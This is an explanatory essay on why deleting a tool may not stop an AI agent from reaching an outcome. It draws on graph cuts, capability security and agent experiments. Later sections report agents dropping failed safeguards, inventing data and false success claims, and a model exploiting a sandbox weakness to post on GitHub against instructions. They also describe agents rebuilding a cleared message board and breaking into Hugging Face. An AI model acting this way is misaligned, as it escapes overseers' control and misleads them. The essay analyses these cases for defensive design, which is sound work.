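The block covers only requests made by tagging Grok in a reply. It gives someone who posts a photo some protection against the most public form of the abuse, in which a stranger tags Grok under the photo and the altered picture appears in the same thread. It doesn't stop Grok from editing the photo when asked another way. The setting also applies only to a person's own uploads, so it doesn't help if somebody else posts a picture of them.

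The option's wording matters because a user who reads that Grok can't modify their photo may reasonably think the photo is fully protected, when the option blocks only one way of asking Grok to modify it.

### People found the other routes

xAI restricted particular features, and people who wanted the images got them from Grok through others. Grok didn't have to persist at anything. In none of these reports did it carry a refused request from the public replies over to the app, or look for another way to post after xAI disabled its account in July. A person opened a different feature and asked, and the software there ran the request as usual. As xAI describes the X account, it replies when somebody tags it, so it had little occasion to pursue a goal of its own.

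An agent with several tools can switch from one to another without a person's help. Suppose the developer of the office agent removes its chat tool. If a colleague in accounts notices that the usual message hasn't arrived, opens the agent's web page and asks whether the March invoices are ready, the agent can answer there, but it was the colleague who found the other route. If nobody asks, and the agent puts the same sentence in a ticket comment after its call to Slack fails, the agent has found another route itself, whether or not it treated the failed call as a ban.

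The colleague learns about the invoices either way, but the developer has to look in different places. If a person found the other route to the agent, the developer has to list every page and app through which people can reach it and apply the rule to each. xAI's January limits did not cover them all. If the agent found the route itself, the developer has to look at which other tools it has and how likely it is to use them after a refusal. The logs should show which case it was, because the exchange on the web page begins with a person's question in the first case, while in the second the refused call and the ticket comment appear in the same run with no new request between them.

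## Does removing a tool remove the ability it served?

Removing a tool takes away an agent's ability to bring about an outcome only if every sequence of actions the agent could take to reach that outcome uses the tool. For example, the office agent has four ways to ensure that a colleague in accounts learns the March invoices are ready, and deleting the chat tool removes one of them.

The developer therefore has to decide which outcome to prevent before she can tell whether a restriction is enough. If she only wants to keep the agent's posts out of the accounts channel because people there find them annoying, revoking its Slack token is enough until someone issues a new one. Similarly, xAI's suspension of Grok's public account in July 2025 stopped the account's posts, although the Grok app went on producing text.

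But she may want the colleague to hear nothing until somebody has checked the totals. In that case, the agent still has three ways to reach the colleague without the token. If she wants no information about the invoices to leave the agent at all, even the ticket's status is a problem, because the colleague would learn about as much from seeing it change from "open" to "done" as from reading a sentence.

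### Routes and cuts

It helps to draw the routes as a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. For the office agent, each link is an action or event that carries the message one stage further:

```
agent → chat tool       → accounts channel → colleague
agent → ticket tool     → ticket comment   → colleague
agent → document editor → shared document  → colleague
agent → browser         → email            → colleague
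```

A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no path from the agent to the outcome. Removing only the link to the chat tool isn't a cut, because the other three routes are intact. Removing any one link from each of the four routes is a cut. For example, the developer could delete the chat tool, turn off comments, make the document read-only and block the email site. In 1927 Karl Menger proved that the smallest number of links in a cut equals the largest number of routes that have no link in common. Here that number is four, so removing any three links leaves at least one route open.

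The drawing leaves out the harness, which every route passes through. Switching the harness off cuts all four routes, but it also stops the agent from processing invoices. The developer needs to block the agent from reaching the colleague without disconnecting it from its work, which may not be possible. If the ticket system can't allow status updates while refusing comments, she has to give up either the restriction or the updates.

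*On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) traces the search for the smallest cut to a secret 1955 report that T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross wrote for the US Air Force on how to interrupt Soviet rail traffic. They modelled the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe as 44 points and 105 links, each with a capacity. They found a way to move 163,000 tons through the network, and a set of links, which they labelled "the bottleneck", with the same total capacity. Since traffic can't exceed the capacity of any cut it has to cross, no larger flow or smaller cut was possible.

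An agent that loses one tool may still be able to do the same job by combining others. For example, it can save a file with one tool and attach it to a ticket with another. A list that shows each tool separately makes this easy to miss. Harris and Ross gave a similar warning about railways, that trains might still get through by other routes even with every through line out of action. Most specialists at the time thought of a railway network as a collection of separate through lines.

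Computer security adopted similar drawings. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing describe security teams mapping an intruder's possible paths by hand, which becomes impractical beyond about a hundred points. Their program takes a description of the network and an unsafe state, and builds a graph of the steps an intruder could take to reach that state. They show that the graph includes every such path the description allows. It will miss any path that depends on a fact the description omits, such as that the office agent's browser can open email.

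Jha and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest set of steps to remove is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. It is much harder than finding an ordinary cut because the same kind of step can appear in many places, so one security measure may remove many links at once, and the measures overlap. They offer a faster method that gives an approximate answer, with a proven limit on how far it can be from the best one. A developer can check four routes by hand, but a company with dozens of agents and hundreds of tools would need software like this and an accurate description of them.

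### How much difference one tool makes

The graph shows whether a message can get through. To estimate how often it does, one needs probabilities, and the ones here are invented. Suppose a chat message reaches the colleague with probability 0.95, a ticket comment with 0.9, a note in the shared document with 0.6 and an email with 0.5. Suppose also that the routes succeed or fail independently. An agent that tries several routes fails only if all of them fail, so its chance of success is

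$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

where each p is the probability for one route. With all four routes, P is 0.999. Without chat it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.98. For an agent that tries everything, losing the chat tool makes almost no difference.

Most agents may not try every available route. If the office agent looks for another route only one time in five, its chance of getting a message through without chat is 0.2 × 0.98, or about 0.20. With chat, it would have succeeded about 96% of the time. Removing chat therefore prevents most of its messages, even though it could still send nearly all of them if it always looked for another route.

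| Routes still open | Agent that always tries them all | Agent that looks one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, document and email | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Document and email | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Email | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If the agent always looks for another way, the developer benefits most from closing the last route, which lowers the figure from 0.50 to zero. If it seldom looks, removing chat already gave her most of the benefit. She therefore needs to know which kind of agent she has before deciding how much work to put into the remaining routes. Even with the same permissions, switching to a newer model that always looks for another way would raise the figure in the first row from 0.20 to 0.98.

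The assumption that the routes are independent is doubtful, because they all fail when the colleague is on holiday. If comments fail only on the days she is away, the document and the email add nothing, and the agent's chance is 0.90 instead of 0.98. It can't be lower than 0.90, however the routes are related, because comments alone give the agent that chance. So the conclusion about the agent that always tries doesn't depend on independence.

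### Sixty attempts

The number of attempts also matters. If the developer has closed every obvious route and a single attempt now has a 1% chance of getting a message through, the chance that at least one of sixty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. It passes one half at the sixty-ninth attempt. An OpenClaw agent that made one attempt at each of its half-hourly checks would make sixty attempts in thirty hours, and sixty agents could make the same number at once.

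The accuracy of the 45% depends on where the 1% comes from. If a human reviewer wrongly approves one message in a hundred, each new message has its own 1% chance of getting out, and the calculation holds fairly well. But the 1% might instead be the developer's doubt about whether she revoked the right token. In that case, the first attempt succeeds if she revoked the wrong one, and otherwise every attempt fails, so the chance of a message getting out is 1% whether the agent tries once or sixty times.

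A fixed rule in software usually gives the same result on every attempt, while a check that relies on a person's attention or another model's judgement can vary from one message to the next. Repeated attempts are therefore a bigger worry with human approval than with a revoked token.

### Routes through other programs

In all four routes in the drawing, the agent operates the tools and the colleague ends up reading what the agent wrote. Other routes run through programs that belong to somebody else. Suppose the company has connected its ticket system to Slack, so that a bot posts each new ticket comment in the accounts channel. Even if the office agent loses its chat tool, its token and its Slack account, its ticket comments will still appear in the channel under the bot's name.

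In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. Permission is what a program is allowed to do to the things it can reach directly. Authority is every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs it is allowed to interact with. In their example, Alice has permission to read a system file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission. Alan Karp gives a shorter example in a discussion-group thread (Karp and Miller, 2026). Someone with permission to use a service that updates a database on request has the authority to make that update.

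Withdrawing "chat:write" removes the agent's permission to post messages directly, but the agent can still put text in the accounts channel as long as the bot copies the agent's comments there.

Miller and Shapiro explain how much the arrangement of permissions alone can show about authority. If no chain of permissions connects the agent to the channel, the developer can be confident that the agent can't send messages there, leaving aside routes that nobody intended for communication. If there is a chain, the agent may be able to, depending on what the programs along the way do. For example, a bot that posts status changes but ignores comments would not pass on the agent's sentence. The developer can rely on that if she has checked the bot, but she would have to check again whenever someone changed its settings.

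Permissions themselves can change, which adds further routes. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) consider how to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever get at a particular file. This requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. For the office agent, the graph should include the manager who might click "allow" when the harness requests the missing scope.

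The same paper sets out the principle of least privilege, under which every program should run with the fewest privileges it needs for its job. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether this means least permission or least authority, and think the difference is enormous. Their example is the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window and perhaps save a game. On ordinary operating systems it runs with all of its user's authority, so it could also read the user's email. The office agent's browser similarly needs to open only suppliers' websites but can also open the company's email.

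*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro) describes a way to lend access that the lender can withdraw from everyone at once. Alice gives Bob a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages to Carol, instead of a direct connection to her. Alice can turn off the forwarder, and when she does, Bob and anyone he has shared it with lose their access. A gateway can do the same for Slack if the agent never holds the token itself. Turning off the gateway's Slack connection wouldn't stop the ticket bot, though, because the bot has its own connection.

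Programs like the bot are a familiar source of trouble. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

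According to Hardy, the compiler failed because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using. The code was correct until somebody added the licence. The ticket bot could fail in much the same way. It was harmless while only staff wrote comments, but once the company gives an agent access to tickets, the agent can use the bot's access to Slack, even though nobody has changed the bot's code.

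An agent such as OpenClaw can also be a confused deputy, if a stranger's text leads it to use its owner's access for the stranger's purposes. Hardy's remedy is to replace file names with what security engineers call capabilities (unrelated to a model's skills), which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user at Tymshare couldn't have handed over a capability for the billing file, because he didn't have one.

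Miller and colleagues think capabilities make confused deputy attacks easier to avoid but don't rule them out, because a program still has to use each capability for its proper purpose. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, and gave the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks.

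### Listing every channel

Suppose the developer wants to be certain that the agent can't pass on anything about the invoices. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a similar case, in which a customer gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that it can't send the data to the program's owner. Lampson points out that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program while it runs, not part of the program itself. The same is true of taking tools away from a model.

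His first rule is total isolation, which means a confined program must not call any other program. This is sufficient but, as he says, "quite impractical". The office agent would lose access to its tickets, document and browser, so it couldn't do its job.

His second rule lets the program call other programs if each is either trusted or also confined. Under this rule, the company could keep the ticket system if it trusted the system not to pass anything on. Otherwise it would have to confine the ticket system too, which means disconnecting the bot and any email notifications.

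A program trusted in this sense has to guard against every possible leak. Lampson sorts the channels into stored data that another program can read, channels with a legitimate purpose, and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. Someone has to list every channel and block it. He believes this is possible, since the number of channels is finite, but doubts that any rigorous method will find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

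Blocking covert channels completely can take a lot of resources. Lampson suggests a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting how much information the channels can carry. Whether that is enough depends on what the customer wants to prevent. A channel with very little capacity could hardly carry the 500 messages that Chris Boyd's assistant sent, but it might carry a password.

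Saltzer and Schroeder explain that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because one has to show that the system's designers anticipated every possible threat. The office agent's developer can test whether the chat tool is off by sending a call and checking whether it is refused, but no single test will show her that the agent has no way to reach the colleague.

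Two of their other principles make the problem more manageable. The first is to refuse access by default, as an allowlist does. A mistake in an allowlist tends to stop the agent's work, so somebody complains, whereas a gap in a blocklist may go unnoticed. The second is to check every access and to be suspicious of any system that saves time by reusing an earlier answer, as a harness does when it keeps using an old list of tools.

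### What a partial restriction can still do

The developer might reply that she never expected to close every route. Removing chat may make unwanted messages rarer, slower and easier to notice, and that may be all she needs.

She is probably right that they will be rarer. In the invented example, the chance of getting a message through fell from 96% to 20% for an agent that seldom looked for other routes. In a real case, the subscriber limit on Grok's public image replies had many gaps, but the number of images on X still fell significantly.

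Saltzer and Schroeder defend least privilege partly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Removing a tool still brings both benefits when it doesn't cut off all of the model's access. If a strange message appears in the accounts channel and the office agent has no Slack token, an investigator can start with the programs that have one.

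Saltzer and Schroeder thought it would be wrong to call a system secure if it prevented mistakes but couldn't keep out a determined user. Many computer systems of their time were like this, with features that might make accidental breaches so rare that any breach was probably intentional. Removing a chat tool works in much the same way if the model has other ways to send messages. It should help a good deal with an agent that posts out of habit, and much less with one that keeps looking for a way to deliver its message.

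Delay is less effective against software than against people. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the "work factor", the effort needed to get round a protection compared with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, which may be enough to stop someone typing guesses by hand. A computer that tries a million a second can go through them all in less than half a second. An employee who has to fill in a form to post in Slack might not bother, but tedium doesn't deter an agent, and another attempt usually takes little effort.

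The case for partial restrictions is strongest when failed attempts set off an alarm. Lampson observes that a misbehaving program may get caught trying to escape. The same routes remain open, but the agent has less time to find them. Suppose the agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt also faces a 5% chance that each failure leads someone to stop it. Its chance of succeeding within sixty attempts falls from 45% to about 16%, or to about 5% if each failure has a 20% chance of getting it stopped.

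That benefit depends on the agent running into refusals. The agent has permission to write ticket comments, so they go through and the log shows an ordinary update. Removing chat could also make the agent's messages harder to spot, since a whole team reads the accounts channel while perhaps one person follows the ticket.

Saltzer and Schroeder are cautious about relying on records of break-ins for a related reason. They compare such records to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the damage will show. But breaking into a computer usually causes no physical damage, and a clever attacker can erase the traces.

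How much the developer's reply matters depends on the harm she is worried about. An agent that used to send a hundred unwanted messages a month and now sends twenty is much less annoying. But if the agent knows a password, the first message that reveals it does all the damage, even if the restriction stopped four others. In that case, it may be easier to keep the password from the agent.

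## What do experiments show when agents are told to stop or lose a tool?

Deleting the office agent's chat tool stops most of its messages if the agent seldom looks for another way to send them, but almost none if it always looks. The rates in that example were invented, and finding real ones requires observing agents.

### A rule in the prompt, or a shorter list

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared a written rule about tools with a filtered tool list. The test uses 507 tools for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, sorted into six domains that include payments, messaging and analytics. Each agent may use tools from only one domain, and Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempt agents to use a tool from another. For example, an agent that manages customer records is asked to update a client's record, which it has permission to do, and to charge the client's card for a renewal,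 which it doesn't.

Three models attempted every task under three conditions. With no guidance, the model saw the tools of both domains, between 71 and 182 in total, and wasn't told which were allowed. With an allowlist in the prompt, it saw the same tools, but its system message listed the ones it could call and prohibited the rest, however a request was framed. With filtering, a gateway removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model read it. The gateway also checked each call, in case the model tried to call a tool it hadn't been shown.

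| Model | Forbidden calls with no guidance | With an allowlist in the prompt | With filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97 of 200 (48.5%) | 74 (37.0%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 132 of 200 (66.0%) | 8 (4.0%) | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 137 of 200 (68.5%) | 23 (11.5%) | 0 |

The rates for no guidance, 48.5–68.5%, are a baseline. According to the description of the method, models in that condition were told nothing about permissions, so a model that charged the card was just picking the tool that fitted the request. The rates for disobedience are in the next column, 4.0–37.0%. Lee and Lee nevertheless cite the baseline figures as the rates "under prompt-only control", and Uppala's own abstract also suggests that the models had been told not to use the tools.

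The rule cut forbidden calls from that baseline by about 94% for Llama and 83% for Claude, but only 24% for Qwen. When a request merely implied the forbidden action, Qwen made slightly more forbidden calls with the rule than without it, 29 in 50 tasks compared with 26. The difference could easily be due to chance, but anyone relying on the rule would have expected a large fall.

Uppala concludes that access control shouldn't depend on a model's compliance. That is right for a developer who needs a guarantee. One who only wants fewer annoying posts might be happy with Llama's 4%, but she would have to know in advance that her model behaves like Llama and not like Qwen. She couldn't tell from its size, since the two are almost the same size. A written allowlist for 500 tools also adds about 25,000 tokens (short chunks of text) to the prompt by Uppala's estimate, while the gateway added less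 than two milliseconds to each request on a local machine.

These percentages may not apply to the office agent. All three models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Uppala designed the tasks to provoke violations and tried only one wording of the rule. The forbidden tools all handled payments or users' identities, so no task tested whether a model would obey a ban on sending messages.

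The test also forced the model to call a tool every time, so it could not reply "I'm not allowed to charge cards." The forbidden calls still count as violations, because the model could have obeyed the rule by calling a permitted tool. But an agent that can decline in words might commit fewer of them.

### What the zeros count

Uppala correctly describes the zeros as true "by construction", since a model can't successfully call a refund tool that is missing from its list and that the gateway would refuse to run. The test recorded only which tool the model selected, so it doesn't show whether an agent would have brought about the same outcome with the tools it had left. The same test on the office agent would count zero calls to the chat tool even if every message about the March invoices reached the colleague as a ticket comment.

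Lee and Lee measured whether protected data leaked. In 219 trials with adversarial requests, the data leaked in 56 when only the prompt forbade it and in 54 when a filter removed tools from the model's list. Hiding tools made almost no difference, presumably because the data leaked through tools the agents were still allowed to use. Both set-ups handled 219 of 220 harmless requests successfully, so an operator who tested only harmless requests would not have noticed the problem.

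Changing what the tools returned worked much better. In another of their experiments, protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the prompt told it to respect the restriction. A prompt could hardly have prevented this, since a model has to receive data before it can decide to leave it alone. When software enforced the restriction on the tool call, the fields reached the model in none of the 105 cases. But the software protected only the fields it had been given by name, and sensitive values got through in all seven cases where they were elsewhere.

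### Taking away a group chat

AI Village gives agents far more freedom than either of those tests. The non-profit Sage has run it since April 2025, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google account, and they all share a group chat. The organisers set a goal, such as raising money for charity, and publish what the agents do.

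One goal in the AI Village was to play as many games as possible in a week. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that agents announced in the chat which games they were beating, and that others copied those choices and got higher totals than they would have alone. When the team later repeated the goal without letting agents share information in the chat, each agent stuck with the first game it had landed on.

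The agents could still play games without the chat, because they played them on their own computers. But they lost the information that had led some of them to switch to a better game. A developer who deletes a chat tool may be thinking only of the messages the agent will stop sending. If the tool also reads the channel, the agent stops receiving messages too, which may change how it does the rest of its work.

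This evidence is thin, though. Tekofsky gives the comparison one sentence, with no scores and no explanation of how the team prevented sharing. Deleting the chat tool, hiding the other agents' messages and asking the agents to keep quiet would each test something different. The Village also runs only one copy of each model, with a memory that builds up over months, so a result may reflect one agent's history more than the model. Tekofsky calls the project's findings "existence proofs", meaning they show that something can happen but not how often.

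An agent is sometimes better off without the chat. While the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 told the others about a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. They all accepted the claim and lost over eight hours of work as a result. In a few experiments, one agent pursued one of the Village's goals alone and typically did about as well as the whole group.

At least one agent also uses the chat to get other kinds of work done. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so the organisers gave it a command line but no control of a graphical screen. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that it manages pretty well but sometimes has to ask other agents to carry out tasks on a screen. It therefore has the authority to get a button clicked, even though it has no permission to click one itself. Without the chat, it would lose that authority unless it could ask the other agents some other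 way.

### The Christmas emails

In December 2025 the organisers told the agents to do random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, to thank him for his contributions to computing. Pike reacted furiously in public.

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the Village's published logs. The agent used the ordinary Gmail website through the browser on its own computer. Over several short sessions, it filled in Pike's address, the subject and six paragraphs of thanks. It then clicked "Send" and checked that its sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59. It had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who also designed programming languages. The office agent could also use a webmail site to email its colleague.

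The organisers had had some warning. That autumn, the Village's Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims, such as partnerships that didn't exist. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

After Pike's complaint, the organisers changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited emails, and also messaged them with the same instruction. Binksmith, one of the project's creators, described these changes in a reply quoted by Willison. The agents kept their Google accounts because the project is meant to test whether they can do real-world tasks such as running a shop. Binksmith said the agents were "taking it on board" so far, but he was writing about that same day's run, so he had very little evidence.

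Willison at first thought it would have been better to disable the accounts. He then realised that agents with unrestricted use of a computer might find another way to send email, so the organisers needed to instruct the agents either way. They could have disabled the accounts as well, but the agents also use those accounts to sign in to other websites for their work.

They later added an approval step. Before contacting a stranger, an agent has to submit the recipient and the text through an approval tool, and the staff approve the message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to message AI systems outside the Village.

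This approval step is weaker than a harness setting that holds every call until a person decides. As Binksmith describes it, the agent has to remember to ask, and if the staff say no, the agent is "prompted not to perform the outreach" but still has Gmail. The step therefore depends on the agent following instructions both to ask and to accept a refusal, although it gives the staff a record of requests to compare with the mail the agents sent.

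There are some signs that the rules affect what the agents do. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, describes a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders. The agents had rules against contacting strangers and hesitated to open social media accounts. They put more effort into making the campaign easy to verify than into reaching possible donors. But Kozobarich doesn't count violations, and we can't know how the same agents would have behaved without the rules. They might have built elaborate verification procedures anyway, as agents in the Village tend to do with most goals.

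### When a step fails

An agent that has lost a tool often finds out by getting an error. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) made tools fail on purpose to study what agents do after errors. Each of their tasks requires a safeguard before the main action, such as backing up a file before editing it, scanning a report before uploading it, or checking access before querying a database. The equivalent in the office would be an agent that must get its totals checked before it tells accounts about a batch. If the checking service is down, the agent can wait, report the problem, find an equivalent check, or send the message unchecked.

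The researchers ran seven models on 12 tasks, for a total of 756 runs. They judged each run by what happened to the files, uploads and queries rather than by the agent's own report. When they made the safeguard fail, agents went ahead without it in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally, or 16.5%. When they injected failures at random, this happened in 9 of 247.

Those percentages don't capture every unprotected run, because an agent that never tries the safeguard never sees it fail. Even with every service working, agents acted without protection in 84 of 251 runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a failure, but in 25 of the 36 runs where the safeguard was set to fail, it acted without protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the safeguard in all 36 of its runs.

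In one part of a follow-up experiment, Qwen Plus encountered the failed check in only 11 of 36 runs, and it went ahead unprotected in all 11. The overall rate of 31% could mislead a developer into thinking that the agent usually respects a failed check, because it includes the 25 runs in which the agent didn't encounter one. An estimate of how likely an agent is to look for another route after a refusal should count only the runs in which it was refused.

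The wording of the error message made little difference in the follow-up by Ma and colleagues, which used four models and 1,296 runs. Agents dropped the safeguard in 43 of 143 runs when the message described the step as failed, 44 of 143 when it described the step as incomplete, and 48 of 142 when it gave the outcome as unknown. In 68 runs, agents continued with unprotected operations even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

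Some models dropped the safeguard more often after repeated failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 7 of 36 runs when the researchers allowed for one failure, in 16 when they allowed for two, and in 20 when they allowed for three. Qwen Plus showed no such rise. A test with only one failure may therefore understate how often an agent drops a safeguard after several.

Checking the finished work would not have revealed the problem either. In 39 of the 50 runs where an agent dropped the safeguard after a failure in the main experiment, it still produced what the user had asked for.

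These results apply only loosely to a deleted chat tool. The researchers made tools fail but left them in place, and trying again can make sense when a service may come back. Skipping the safeguard was also easy, because an agent could still finish the task without it. The office agent has to do extra work to deliver its message without chat, so it may carry on less often than these agents did. On the other hand, these agents ignored explicit requirements, whereas a ticket comment breaks no rule unless somebody has written one.

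Ma and colleagues then added a check outside the model that refused any action whose safeguard was missing. In a new set of 864 runs, agents acted without a safeguard 97 times, all in the third of runs that lacked this check. As with Uppala's filter, zero unprotected actions is the expected result when the check works. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more interesting.

When the protection services were failing and agents received only a plain refusal, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks. It finished 21 of 33 when the refusal included guidance on permitted ways to meet the requirement. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35 with the guidance, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did nearly as well without it. The agents had the same recovery tools either way, so the improvement came from the harness's guidance.

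If the harness returns only "refused", the office agent has to work out what to do next. A developer who doesn't want the colleague notified could have the harness return "Chat is closed. Don't notify accounts another way. Mark the batch as done and stop." This message would have the same weaknesses as any other instruction, but the agent would read it at the moment when it might otherwise look for another way to reach the colleague.

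### When the tool isn't there

When a tool is missing, an agent should usually stop and tell the user that the message didn't go out. Uppala's main test couldn't show whether agents do this, because it forced a call every time. In the recovery experiment, the blocked agents left tasks unfinished, 26 out of 35 for GPT-4o mini. That is safe, but the user also needs to know that the task is unfinished and why.

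An agent may instead report a success that never happened. Shapira and colleagues saw this in several cases in their two-week study. It also happened in AI Village, where o3 habitually made up plausible placeholders when it couldn't find real data and later treated them as genuine. Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to make something up and then did. Some of these agents reported actions they had never taken.

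That is about one summary in 1,700. It isn't the rate of false reports, because the count leaves out every false claim an agent made without first stating an intention. Those claims seem to include the invented partnerships in the autumn emails.

False reports can also become more exaggerated over time. Kozobarich describes how agents in the Village pitched a benefits checker to Heifer International, a charity, and got a polite rejection that was probably automated. The agents recorded this reply in their memory files as evidence that the checker was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using it to check the eligibility of over 100 million people. An office agent that loses its chat tool and notes "accounts informed" in its memory could likewise repeat the error with every batch, because the next run would start from that note.

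Many developers would prefer the agent to ask someone. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study often did, returning to their owners for instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent in the Village, spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It concluded that it was trapped and posted an appeal online titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The organisers eventually stepped in.

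If the office agent can reach its manager only through Slack, a developer who closes Slack leaves it unable to ask the manager anything and takes away its best way of reporting that something is wrong. In some set-ups it can ask another agent, but the answer may be a weak check. Kozobarich recounts a case from Shapira and colleagues in which two agents rightly turned down a suspicious request but treated their agreement as independent confirmation, even though both had relied on the same possibly compromised sign of identity.

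An agent can also meet a goal literally by doing something broader than the user wanted. When the goal was to get an inbox down to zero, Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once. As far as we know, it wasn't missing a tool, but taking away a precise tool may make this kind of action more likely. An office agent that can't message one colleague might mark the ticket as urgent, which in some companies would notify the whole department instead of one person.

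She can test her own agent by running it on the same batch of invoices with and without the chat tool, in a copy of the office systems where no real colleague receives anything. She should check the tickets, the shared document and the outgoing email as well as the agent's final report. She can't learn much from a handful of runs. Even if no message gets through in sixty independent runs, the true rate could still be nearly 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.95^60 is about 0.05. The result would apply only to the model she tested, with the tools it had at the time.

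## What have agents done when a channel was closed to them?

In 2026 OpenAI confirmed three cases in which its agents posted messages in places it hadn't intended. One agent published its results on GitHub although its instructions allowed only Slack. Others left notes for each other in a shared internal service, and set up a second message board after OpenAI cleared the first. In the third case, agents posted on a German wiki. OpenAI was training and evaluating models for other purposes, not testing whether they respect a closed channel, so the agents came across the restrictions in the course of their work, as the office agent would.

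### Results meant only for Slack

OpenAI was evaluating a model built to work alone for very long periods. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Entrants submit results by opening a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) on GitHub, where anyone can read it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was working on a contest and found a better way to lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which said to use GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that should have blocked the connection to GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then submitted its results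 in a GitHub pull request. Earlier models had found no weakness and had given up on that part of the task.

OpenAI soon closed the request, but other entrants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest.

The conflict between the two instructions explains why the model tried GitHub. It doesn't fully explain the hour that followed, because by then the sandbox had refused the connection, which was consistent with the Slack instruction. The model may have treated the refusal as a fault to fix. It may also have lost track of the Slack instruction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, though it doesn't attribute this case to forgetting. OpenAI hasn't published the exact instruction or the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether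 either happened.

OpenAI describes another incident from the same period that is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a security check blocked it. It bypassed the check, and said it was doing so both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

The pull request was public and other people cited it, so it certainly existed. OpenAI is the only source for the hour, the weakness in the sandbox and the comparison with earlier models. The company doesn't say how many earlier models it tried or how many runs each had. It calls them "less persistent", but it also says they failed to find a vulnerability, so they may have lacked the skill as well as the inclination. OpenAI paused internal access to the new model after incidents like these and later restored it with more monitoring.

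### A message board that came back

OpenAI intends its agents to work separately in most of its training and evaluation. Each runs in its own sandbox, often with no internet access and no tool for contacting other agents. In spring 2026, however, many of the sandboxes could reach the same internal service, which the agents needed for their work.

In May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have a copy, and left a note in the shared service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. They used credentials OpenAI had given them and didn't exploit any flaw.

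OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note asking others for a file |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board, and the on-call staff advise that the evaluation needn't stop |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service unavailable |
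| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and makes fixes |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board in the same service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and disables the parts of the service they used for messages |

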